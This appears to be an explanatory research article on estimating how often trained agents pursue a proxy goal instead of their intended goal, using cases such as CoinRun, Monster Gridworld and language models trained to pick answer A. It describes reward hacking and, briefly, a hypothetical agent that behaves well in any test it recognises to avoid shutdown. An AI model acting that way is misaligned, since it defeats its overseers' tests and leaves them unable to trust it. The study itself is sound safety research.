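# Estimating how likely a trained agent is to pursue its intended goal from a few dissimilar documented cases

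## What is being estimated and from what

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers trained it to pursue, called the intended goal. Researchers first demonstrated it in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The goal the agent pursues instead is called a proxy goal. It earned high reward in training because it coincided with the intended goal, but in the new situations the two goals require different behaviour.

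The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and picks up a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The designers intended the agent to get the coin, but "move right" better describes what it had learned.

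Here, "goal" describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally or desires it. The definition also requires competence. An agent that gets stuck in a corner when the scenery changes has lost its capabilities, which is a different and usually milder failure than pursuing the wrong goal.

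The 2022 definitions differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues require low reward in the new environment and behaviour that is better explained by modelling the agent as goal-directed than as a mechanical rule-follower. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low the reward must be. This hardly matters for a demonstration, since the coin agent is a clear case on any reading, but counting cases requires a threshold.

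### Why success in training leaves the goal open

In every CoinRun training level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that heads right do the same things and collect the same reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call such a level non-distinguishing, meaning that every way of acting that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The level therefore gives no training signal against the proxy. A separating test is a situation in which the two goals require different behaviour, such as a level with the coin halfway along.

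A few separating situations in the training data may not be enough to rule out an agent that follows the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of these situations in training is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum, some agent that follows the proxy everywhere still counts as good enough. Suppose one level in a thousand has a misplaced coin and total reward per level runs from 0 to 1. Ignoring the coin then lowers average reward by at most 0.001, and training runs routinely miss the optimum by more than that.

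Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more general version. If training does not distinguish the designers' objective from another goal that diverges badly from it elsewhere, a training method that could produce any agent capable in training may produce one that pursues the other goal. The result does not establish how likely this is. Shah and colleagues explain that the goal an agent ends up with depends on inductive biases (a learning method's leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as a network's random starting values.

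Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found that changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred. A training setup, meaning one combination of environment, training method and training data, can therefore produce different outcomes on different runs. Its rate is the share of those runs that yield a proxy-pursuing agent, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

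### The question and three possible answers

The estimate is the probability that this agent will pursue the intended goal in its first separating test. The arithmetic is easier to follow if p is the probability that the agent pursues the proxy and 1 − p is the probability that it pursues the intended goal. Both probabilities assume that the agent acts competently in the test. The chance that it breaks down needs a separate estimate.

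A small set of cases will serve to illustrate the methods. It consists of eight training setups from the two 2022 papers. Six of them produced an agent that pursued a proxy:

- CoinRun with a fixed coin
- Maze with the cheese always in the same corner
- Keys and Chests, a game of gathering keys to open chests
- Monster Gridworld, a game of apples, shields and monsters, with 25-step training episodes
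- Evaluating Expressions, in which a language model does arithmetic
- Cultural Transmission, in which an agent learns a route by following a guide

Two of the eight setups produced the intended behaviour: CoinRun with coins placed randomly during part of training, and Monster Gridworld with 100-step training episodes. The other six showed the failure, but this proportion does not establish its true base rate.

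The rate among the documented cases is six in eight, or 75%. Once someone has decided how to code each case, this rate is certain, because it describes only the contents of two papers.

The average rate over a population of setups is a different quantity. Defining it requires specifying the population, such as all game-like environments with a plausible proxy or all commercial training runs. The eight setups are at best a non-random sample from that population.

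The quantity to estimate is the probability for one new setup, the one that produced the agent under examination. It can differ from the population average once anything particular is known about the setup, for example that its designers varied the position of the coin.

Medical statisticians meet the same distinction when they combine trials of a treatment that works better in some places than in others. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) separate inference about the average effect from inference about the whole distribution of effects, and suggest that analyses as usually conducted often fail to provide the key results. *Random effects meta‐analysis* likewise lists the overall mean, the amount of variation between studies and the effect in a future setting as separate quantities one might want to know.

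Two imaginary populations show why the distinction matters. In population A, every setup yields a proxy-pursuing agent in 75% of its runs. In population B, three quarters of the setups always yield one and the rest never do. The average is 75% in both, so even a precise estimate of it can't distinguish A from B. The probability of a proxy outcome in a single run of a new setup is also 75% in either population, if nothing else is known about the setup. But the setup's own rate is 75% in A and either 0 or 100% in B. If two agents are trained in that setup with independent seeds, the chance that both pursue the proxy is about 56% in A (0.75 × 0.75) and 75% in B. In B, one test result also shows how every later run of the setup will turn out, while in A it doesn't change the prediction.

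### A small update

Bayes' rule is the natural tool for getting from cases to a probability. It starts from a prior, the set of probabilities held before seeing some piece of data. The likelihood is the probability of that data under each candidate answer. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the posterior, the set of probabilities to hold afterwards. *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* describe this as values gaining plausibility if they predicted the data relatively well and losing it if they predicted the data poorly.

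To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that all setups share one proxy rate of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%. We have no reason to favour any of these values, so we give each a prior of 20%. We then observe one documented case, which is a proxy case.

| Candidate rate | Prior | Likelihood of one proxy case | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 | 12% |
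| 50% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 70% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.14 | 28% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 36% |

The fourth column sums to 0.50, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. The probability that the next setup yields a proxy-pursuing agent is the sum of the candidate rates, each multiplied by its posterior: 0.004 + 0.036 + 0.100 + 0.196 + 0.324 = 0.66. Before this case was observed, the same calculation gave 0.50.

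A credible interval is a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability, given the model and the data. Here the 96% credible interval runs from 30 to 90%. That covers most of the scale, so the one case has ruled out very little, even though it moved the central estimate by 16 points. If the agent in the next case pursued its intended goal, the estimate would return to 50%.

The word "prior" has two meanings here. The 20% entries are a prior over rates, set before updating on the documented case. The 66% is a result of that update, but it is also the prior for a new agent, meaning the probability assigned to that agent before anyone has examined it.

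Bayes' rule also makes precise why a good training record is no comfort. For a single agent, the rule takes this form:

odds of intended over proxy, after = odds before × P(record | intended) / P(record | proxy)

If both goals call for the same behaviour in every training level, the two likelihoods are equal and the fraction is 1, so the odds stay the same however many levels the agent completes. Information about the agent's goal has to come from an understanding of what its training method tends to favour, or from other agents that have already met a separating test. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended goal does, or that give more frequent feedback, but they attach no probabilities to this. They also use Bayes' rule to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour in the new environment, and concede that it is "generally hard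 to define a useful prior over objectives".

### How thin the evidence is

That leaves the other agents, and the documented cases are poor evidence for this purpose. Langosco and colleagues set out to give the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They report some frequencies within a setup, such as how often an agent misses a misplaced coin, but they built the setups to exhibit the problem. Shah and colleagues say that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, and that the examples therefore carry little information about how likely it is in practice. To address this, they propose taking features that never varied in training, varying them at test time, and estimating what fraction lead to the failure, which would be a proper rate.

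DeepMind, the company behind that work, made the same request to a wider public in October 2022. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) invited follow-up research on how likely the failure is in practice and asked readers to submit further examples to a public spreadsheet. The spreadsheet is useful, but it collects failures, so people have no reason to add agents that did what their designers intended.

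Later work has mostly explained in more detail how the failure can occur. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise its possibility and do not model inductive bias, which would determine how often the failure occurs. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, extended the demonstrations to language models. They first taught a model to imitate two characters, each of whom answers questions under one label and refuses under another. Further training under one label drove accuracy under the other to zero, although the questions were identical. They offer such models as existence proofs and describe the science of generalization for frontier systems as still in its infancy.

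The coin agent has become the textbook case of goal misgeneralization. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still use it to explain the concept in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey that over 100 experts helped to produce for governments. One evidence gap they list on loss of control is the lack of uncertainty estimates for how relevant capabilities and propensities will develop, and they warn policymakers to prepare for a risk whose likelihood remains uncertain. Four years after the original experiment, there is still no count of comparable agents from which to calculate a failure rate.

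### Who needs the number, and how to get it

If the separating test is easy to run, it makes sense to run it and skip the estimate. But whoever builds the test must first guess the proxy, and Shah and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deployment. They also describe a hypothetical agent that pursues an undesired goal and knows that bad behaviour could get it shut down. Such an agent would behave as intended in any test it recognised.

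An evaluator with a limited budget therefore needs a prior to decide which agents deserve the most searching tests, and how much a single passed test should reassure anyone. A developer needs it to judge whether more varied training data are worth their cost. A forecaster has no agent to test at all, because the system in question may not exist yet. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the forecaster's reason for caring: 

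motives that produce the same behaviour in training can produce radically different behaviour in deployment. The examples in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* include an AI that seeks reward or something close to it, one that plays along in order to gain long-term power, and one with a patchwork of aims tuned to its training tasks.

The procedure for getting from a handful of cases to a usable prior has eight steps.

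1. Decide what counts as one case, and code each documented setup as "proxy" or "intended".
2. Turn the counts into a first probability with a simple counting rule, one that keeps a short run of like cases from producing a certainty.
3. Allow the proxy rate to differ from setup to setup, and estimate the rates together.
4. Choose how widely the rates may spread, since eight cases barely constrain the spread on their own.
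5. Give more weight to the cases that most resemble the agent in question.
6. Correct for the tendency of striking failures to reach print more often than uneventful successes, and for doubtful coding.
7. Repeat the calculation under other defensible assumptions and record how far the answer moves.
8. State the probability with a range wide enough to cover what the earlier steps left unsettled.

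## Turning documented cases into data

An experiment can be counted only if its designers stated an intended goal, a different goal also earned high reward in training, somebody tested the agent in a situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour, and the agent stayed competent in that test. The experiment is coded "proxy" if the agent's behaviour in the test fits the other goal better, and "intended" if it fits the designers' goal better.

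The table applies this to the eight setups. The first four rows come from Langosco and colleagues and the last four from Shah and colleagues.

| Setup | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Change from training to test | Runs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, fixed coin | Get the coin | Move right | Coin at the right-hand end, then anywhere | Several seeds, no number given | Proxy |
| CoinRun, some random coins | Get the coin | Move right | Coin usually at the right-hand end, then anywhere | No number given | Intended |
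| Maze, fixed cheese | Reach the cheese | Go to the upper right corner | Cheese in the corner, then anywhere | Several seeds, no number given | Proxy |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Twice as many chests as keys, then the reverse | Several seeds, no number given | Proxy |
| Monster Gridworld, 25 steps | Collect apples, avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Episodes of 25 steps, then 200 | 8 agents, 100 episodes each | Proxy |
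| Monster Gridworld, 100 steps | Collect apples, avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Episodes of 100 steps, then 200 | 8 agents, 100 episodes each | Intended |
| Evaluating Expressions | Work out the value with as few questions as possible | Ask at least one question, then answer | Two unknowns, then none | 1 model, 100 prompts | Proxy |
| Cultural Transmission | Visit spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | Partner goes the right way, then the wrong way | 1 agent, 100 episodes | Proxy |

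The "runs" column mixes trained agents, test episodes and prompts, because the two papers report different things.

### What happened in each experiment

Both CoinRun rows come from one series of agents, which Langosco and colleagues trained with the coin placed randomly in a different share of levels for each agent. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was always placed randomly, and counted a level as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end. Failures fell sharply when 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and fell further as that share rose. The paper reports these rates only in a graph, so "intended" here means a large improvement rather than a specific failure rate. The case table also combines all the nonzero shares into one row, although each could have had its own.

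An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their fixed-coin agent missed the real coin less often than that baseline predicts, so it may have had a slight tendency to go for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, 10 seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed, and found nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. "Proxy" is the right code even if the first agent had that slight tendency, but the repetition makes the code much safer. Shah and colleagues also found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

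In the maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese. No obvious point in this series separates "proxy" from "intended", so the case table includes only the version in which the cheese never moved.

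Keys and Chests is a weaker case than CoinRun. An agent needs one key to open each chest and receives reward only for opening chests. Training levels had fewer keys than chests, so collecting every key in sight worked well. Test levels had more keys than chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "routinely" collects all the keys first, but they don't give a frequency. Since the agent does open chests along the way, much of the loss is delay.

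In Monster Gridworld, an apple is worth +1 and a collision with a monster is worth -1. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster instead and uses up the shield. Shah and colleagues trained 10 agents at each of three episode lengths (25, 100 and 200 steps), discarded the best and worst of each 10, and tested the remaining eight on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present for the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had little chance to learn that shields are worthless when there are no monsters. In the test, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

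The 200-step agents have no row in the table because nothing changed between their training and their test. Coding the 25-step agents as "proxy" is generous, since Shah and colleagues place them in the middle of a spectrum from "prefer shields always" to "prefer shields only while there are monsters". They report only averages over the eight agents, so readers can't tell whether all eight were halfway along or some had learned the proxy completely.

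In Evaluating Expressions, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten worked dialogues instead of training it in the usual sense. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 prompts for each number. Gopher generated questions about the values it needed when there were one or three unknowns, but it also generated questions when there were none, such as "What's 6?" when the task was to add 6 and 2.

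Evaluating Expressions counts as one case, coded "proxy", rather than as two successes and one failure. When an expression has one or three unknowns, an agent that always asks at least one question behaves the same as an agent that asks only necessary questions. Those tests do rule out another proxy, "always ask exactly two questions", but only the expressions without unknowns separate the intended goal from the proxy in the table.

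In Cultural Transmission, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and received a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, though it could vanish partway through an episode. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere and never vanished. The agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its own negative rewards. Shah and colleagues note that they did not design this failure, which turned up in earlier work on imitation. That makes it the closest of the eight cases to a natural observation, although they still included it because it was a failure.

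The case table leaves out two other examples from the same paper. One is InstructGPT, a language model whose status as a case is in dispute. The other is Tree Gridworld, in which an agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. The agent first learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped out nearly all the trees. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to chop sustainably. The agent never stopped learning and had no separate test, so the same run would be coded "proxy" early on and "intended" later. Counting it as a proxy case would give seven out of nine.

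### A case that resists coding

Langosco and colleagues ran another maze experiment, which they measured better than most of the others. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding trials in which the path to the gem passed through the line).

The behaviour is clear, but the intended goal is not, because training rewarded an object that was both yellow and a line, and nobody had said which property mattered. According to Langosco and colleagues, this is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines, but the agent did as intended if they wanted yellow things. Adding the experiment to the eight setups gives seven proxy cases out of nine if the goal was lines and six out of nine if it was yellow things.

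Later accounts do not settle which goal was intended. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the same experiment with the shapes swapped, so that agents train on a yellow diamond and then choose between a red diamond and a yellow line. They state that the diamond shape was the intended goal. Anyone coding from their summary would enter a proxy case without noticing that the original left the question open. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the preference to agents detecting the object through one of the colour channels that make up the image, and call the choice arbitrary. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in over 100 different ways and found the opposite preference, with shape tending to matter more than colour. It is best to leave the experiment out of the count and record why.

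### Candidates for inclusion

Eight setups are few, but newer experiments could be added. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt three of the earlier environments in simplified form. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse learns in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. The researchers varied the share of separating levels in training from 0 to 10%, with one level in 100,000 as the smallest nonzero share. For comparison, they also trained agents on separating levels only.

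They also compared training methods. The standard one draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. The alternatives aim for minimax regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent earned and the most it could have earned. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and has the agent train on them more often. These include levels where the agent heads for an empty corner while the cheese is elsewhere.

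With standard training, the agents followed the proxy until separating levels made up about 10% of the mixture in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. The regret-based methods generally worked with smaller shares. With the most capable version, which used the exact highest possible score for each level, agents pursued the intended goal at every nonzero share tested. A weaker version that had to estimate that score did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests.

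These experiments have an advantage over the 2022 ones as data because Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured both how well each agent did on ordinary levels and how well it pursued the proxy on separating levels. A low score on the intended goal therefore can't be mistaken for incompetence. But in Cheese on a Dish, they favored the proxy by marking the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, to get a clearer failure. When they marked the dish only once, even standard training was fairly robust with few separating levels. The code assigned to this environment therefore depends partly on how the agent's input was formatted.

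One share of separating levels for each power of ten, plus the two extremes, gives seven mixtures. Across three environments and five versions of the training method, that makes 105 setups, which would far outnumber the original eight cases. Someone who added only standard training with no separating levels would add three proxy cases, making nine proxy cases out of 11. Also adding the versions with 10% separating levels would add three intended cases, making it nine out of 14.

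Seven of the eight original setups are games or simulated worlds, so a language-model case would be especially useful. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) provide one with a proper separating test in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten models on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training questions and equally likely to be in any position in the other. They trained each model with three seeds and tested it on another 135 questions with the answers in random positions.

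The intended goal is to solve the problem, and the proxy is to pick A. Llama 3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, picked A 94% of the time after training with the correct answer always at A, compared with 26% after training with its position shuffled. Its accuracy was 31% with the fixed position and 82% with shuffling. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the rate of picking A rose from 33% to 99%. Larger Qwen2.5 models, given the same questions and rewards, mostly kept solving the problems.

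The models' written reasoning helps show whether the competence condition is met. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. Another language model, acting as judge, found this pattern of sound reasoning and a wrong choice in about 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found it in 19%. Even the lower figure shows that the model had not simply lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

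The study by Mishra and colleagues looks like a good source of cases. If each starting model counts as a different setup, it contributes ten, some of them "proxy" and some "intended". The versions with shuffled answers do not qualify, because "pick A" earned no special reward there. The ten cases are not independent, since they share the same questions, rewards and researchers. Like most of the 2022 cases, they were also set up deliberately. Mishra and colleagues say they made the link between position and correctness strong on purpose, and that weaker links may behave differently.

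### What counts as one case

So far the unit has been the training setup. Someone could defensibly choose a larger or smaller one.

The eight setups span six environments, because CoinRun and Monster Gridworld each appear twice. If each environment is counted once and coded "proxy" when any version of it failed, the count is six out of six. These two environments had mixed results, and counting each as half a "proxy" case gives five out of six.

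At the other extreme, each trained agent could count as a case, but the 2022 papers don't report the number of agents consistently. Monster Gridworld has eight agents in each version. If each of them counts once and matches its version's code, and every other setup counts as one agent, the total is 13 proxy cases out of 22, or 59%. Monster Gridworld then supplies 16 of the 22 cases, only because its researchers stated how many agents they kept.

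Counting test episodes makes matters worse. Four of the setups have usable figures: 800 episodes for each version of Monster Gridworld, 100 prompts without unknowns, and 100 episodes with the anti-expert. If every episode had the same code as its setup, 1,000 out of 1,800 would be proxy cases. Treating these as 1,800 independent observations would give a very narrow margin of error around 56%, but that precision would be spurious. Running more episodes helps us learn about the agents in those four setups, but not about how much the next setup will differ from them.

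The estimate is for an agent from a new setup, so each observation should be a different setup. The number of runs in each setup should still be recorded next to the code, because outcomes can vary from seed to seed, and a setup with one trained agent gives weaker evidence about its own rate than a setup with ten.

#### Comparison arms

The choice with the largest effect is whether to include comparison arms, the versions of an experiment that researchers run to find out what makes the failure go away. Both "intended" codes in the table come from these arms. Counting only the headline arms, which each paper presents as its demonstrations, changes the failure rate from six out of eight to six out of six.

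A rate of 100% is not a credible estimate, because the headline arms are in the papers because the agents failed. Counting only those arms measures how the researchers chose their demonstrations. Adding the comparison arms doesn't make the sample representative. Researchers added random coins and longer episodes to remove the failure, and they could have run one such arm or twenty. The 75% therefore depends on how many remedies two teams happened to try, and on the decision to enter each remedy once.

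A reasonable compromise is to keep a comparison arm if its outcome was still in doubt after training. CoinRun with 2% random coins clearly meets this criterion, since the proxy fits the other 98% of levels perfectly. Monster Gridworld with 100-step episodes is more doubtful, because trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters by step 25, so much of each training episode already separates apples from shields. Dropping that arm gives six out of seven. A stricter analyst would also drop the CoinRun arm, because its training included levels like those in the test. Langosco and colleagues note that this series departs from their usual rule of keeping test levels out of training.

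#### Shared code and shared authors

Langosco and colleagues trained all their game agents with the same algorithm, network type and codebase, on games from a single collection. If that combination favours simple visual or positional cues, it will do so in all four of their setups. The other four cases are more varied: two versions of a small gridworld, a prompted language model and an agent from another project. Three of the four cases in each paper are proxy cases, so giving the two papers equal weight leaves the total at 75%. But the eight cases in the table come from only two groups of researchers, so they are less independent than they seem.

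The 2025 experiments also overlap with the earlier ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues based their environments and network on those of Langosco and colleagues, and David Krueger co-wrote both papers. Cheese in the Corner is better treated as a repetition of the Maze experiment than as a new case. A repetition raises confidence in a code already in the table and can also show that the code depends on details such as the number of separating levels.

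#### Rates or yes-or-no codes

Coding each case as yes or no loses information. The fixed-coin agent and the 25-step shield collectors each count as one proxy case, although the shield collectors were only about halfway to the proxy. Coding the shield collectors as "intended" instead would change the result to five out of eight.

Where a paper reports enough, it is better to place the agent on a scale between the two goals:

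position = (observed rate − rate for an intended agent) / (rate for a pure proxy agent − rate for an intended agent)

Llama 3.1-8B picked A 26% of the time after training on shuffled answers and 94% of the time after training with the answer in a fixed position. An agent following the proxy, which is to always pick A, would do so 100% of the time. Training on the fixed position therefore moved the model (94 − 26) / (100 − 26), or 92%, of the way from the shuffled baseline to the proxy. Shah and colleagues use a similar scale in Tree Gridworld, where 0 is an agent acting at random and 1 is an agent that chops greedily.

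This 92% describes how a trained model answers questions, not the setup's proxy rate. To get the proxy rate, a coder has to choose a cutoff, say 50%, and count the seeds above it. With three seeds, the entry can only be zero, one, two or three out of three.

The next table collects the counts that these choices produce.

| Choice | Proxy cases | All cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight setups as coded | 6 | 8 | 75% |
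| Headline arms only | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 100-step Monster Gridworld dropped | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| 25-step Monster Gridworld coded "intended" | 5 | 8 | 63% |
| Colour-and-shape maze added, shape intended | 7 | 9 | 78% |
| Colour-and-shape maze added, colour intended | 6 | 9 | 67% |
| Three rebuilt environments added, no separating levels | 9 | 11 | 82% |
| The same, plus versions with 10% separating levels | 9 | 14 | 64% |
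| Monster Gridworld agents counted singly | 13 | 22 | 59% |
| Test episodes counted, where reported | 1,000 | 1,800 | 56% |

The shares range from 56 to 100%, and an analyst could arrive at any row without misreporting an experiment. Some rows are much easier to defend than others, but an analyst who tried several and kept the result they liked best could reach almost any figure in that range.

### Writing the coding down first

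The remedy is to write down the rules before computing anything, in enough detail that a second person could apply them and get the same table.

1. Describe the agent that the estimate is for, and the kind of setup that would be informative about it. An estimate for a language model may need different cases from an estimate for a maze agent.
2. State where the cases will come from and the date on which the search ends. Take every qualifying arm from each paper, including those that the abstract doesn't mention.
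3. Write the intended goal and the proxy in one sentence each, from the original paper. If the designers never chose between two readings of the goal, leave the case out.
4. Name the separating test, and check that the two goals really require different behaviour in it. After further training on shuffled answers, some of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested looked cured on maths problems and still favoured option A in other subjects, so the choice of test can decide the code.
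5. Say what will count as competence. Good scores on ordinary levels together with high proxy scores on separating ones are strong evidence. A video of one episode is weak evidence.
6. Set the cutoff between "proxy" and "intended", and say what happens when seeds disagree. Record the raw numbers as well, with trained agents and test episodes in separate columns.
7. Define when two versions of an experiment are separate setups, and which comparison arms count. For a series that varies one setting, decide in advance which values to enter. The two ends are a natural choice.
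8. Record the research team, the codebase and the starting model for each case, and whether the researchers built it to fail. None of this changes the count, but any later adjustment for overlap or selection will need it.
9. Allow the code "unclear". Run the calculation with each unclear case coded both ways, and report both results.
10. Have two people code the cases separately, then date the table and save it. If a rule has to change afterwards, keep the old count next to the new one.

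Nobody can code the eight setups blind, since their outcomes are well known. A team can still use them to draft its coding rules, then apply those rules unchanged to papers none of its members has read.

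## The rule of succession and its variants

Six of the eight setups in the case table are proxy cases, so the raw share is 75%. Raw shares are a poor guide to the next case when cases are few, and they fail when all the cases agree. An analyst who counted only the six headline arms would get 100% and would have to conclude that the next agent could not pursue its intended goal.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a simple remedy in the eighteenth century, which statisticians call the rule of succession. If s of the n cases so far are proxy cases, then

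P(next case is a proxy case) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Six in eight gives 7/10, or 70%, which leaves 30% for the intended goal. Six in six gives 7/8, or 88%.

### Deriving the rule

The earlier example of a small update used five candidate rates and gave each a prior of 20%. Laplace's calculation does the same with every rate from 0 to 1. It starts from a uniform prior, under which the unknown proxy rate θ is as likely to lie between 0 and 1% as between 50 and 51%. If every setup has the same rate θ, a particular sequence of s proxy cases and n − s intended ones has probability θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s). Since the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape as this likelihood. The probability that the next case is a proxy case is the average of θ under the posterior:

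∫ θ^(s + 1) (1 − θ)^(n − s) dθ / ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s) dθ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of θ^a (1 − θ)^b over that range is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. The ratio of the integrals simplifies to (s + 1) / (n + 2). After a single proxy case this is 2/3, close to the 66% from the five candidate rates.

The result can also be derived without calculus, by imagining points thrown at random onto a line from 0 to 1. The first point is a marker, and its position is the unknown rate. The next eight points represent the eight cases, and each one that lands to the left of the marker is a proxy case. These nine points divide the line into ten gaps, and a tenth point is equally likely to land in any of them. If six of the eight points lie to the left of the marker, so do seven of the gaps, and the next case is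 a proxy case with probability 7/10.

The posterior curve is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) and a mean of a / (a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). After s proxy cases and n − s intended ones, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s), so a and b act as pseudocounts, imaginary past observations that represent the prior. Laplace's rule amounts to adding one imaginary proxy case and one imaginary intended case to the real ones.

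For the eight setups, the posterior is Beta(7, 3). Its mean is 70%, and its 95% credible interval runs from about 40% to 93%. The rate has a 91% probability of being above one half.

### Exchangeability

The derivation treats θ as a physical property that all the setups share. Bruno de Finetti showed around 1930 that the weaker assumption of exchangeability is enough. Cases are exchangeable if changing their order or labels would not change one's probabilities. For example, under Laplace's rule, the sequence proxy, intended, proxy, proxy has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. If the intended case comes last instead, the probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is also 1/20. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series of cases to be exchangeable must assign probabilities as if the cases had an unknown common rate with some prior over it. Exchangeability doesn't determine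 that prior, so choosing a uniform one is a separate assumption.

The rule also holds for a finite series. As Zabell recounts in *The Rule of Succession* (1989), two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, showed this in 1799 for tickets drawn from an urn and not put back. If every possible mix of colours is equally likely at the start, the answer is again (s + 1) / (n + 2), regardless of how many tickets the urn holds. The estimate of 70% is therefore the same whether twenty comparable setups will ever exist or twenty million.

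### The sunrise

Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He put the start of history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. These odds were for a person who knew only that the sun had risen that many times. In his next sentence, Laplace added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing can interrupt it. Zabell thinks the example may have brought Laplace more ridicule than anything else he wrote, although critics often quote it without that sentence.

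Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on the same problem, had already warned that such deductions "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature". Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, called the resulting probabilities "merely minima" that other knowledge might raise. De Morgan's description is right for sunrises, because astronomy and the record both support expecting another one. With trained agents, other knowledge can raise or lower the estimate. Someone who knows that the designers scattered the coins in training should estimate below 70%, and someone who knows that no training level separated the two goals should probably estimate above it.

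The rule also assigns a probability of one half before there are any cases. Zabell calls this reliance on indifference its Achilles' heel. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether people who know no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic an even chance of being true. It is just as hard to justify expecting, without any cases, that half of all trained agents will pursue a proxy.

### Jeffreys, Haldane and a run of like cases

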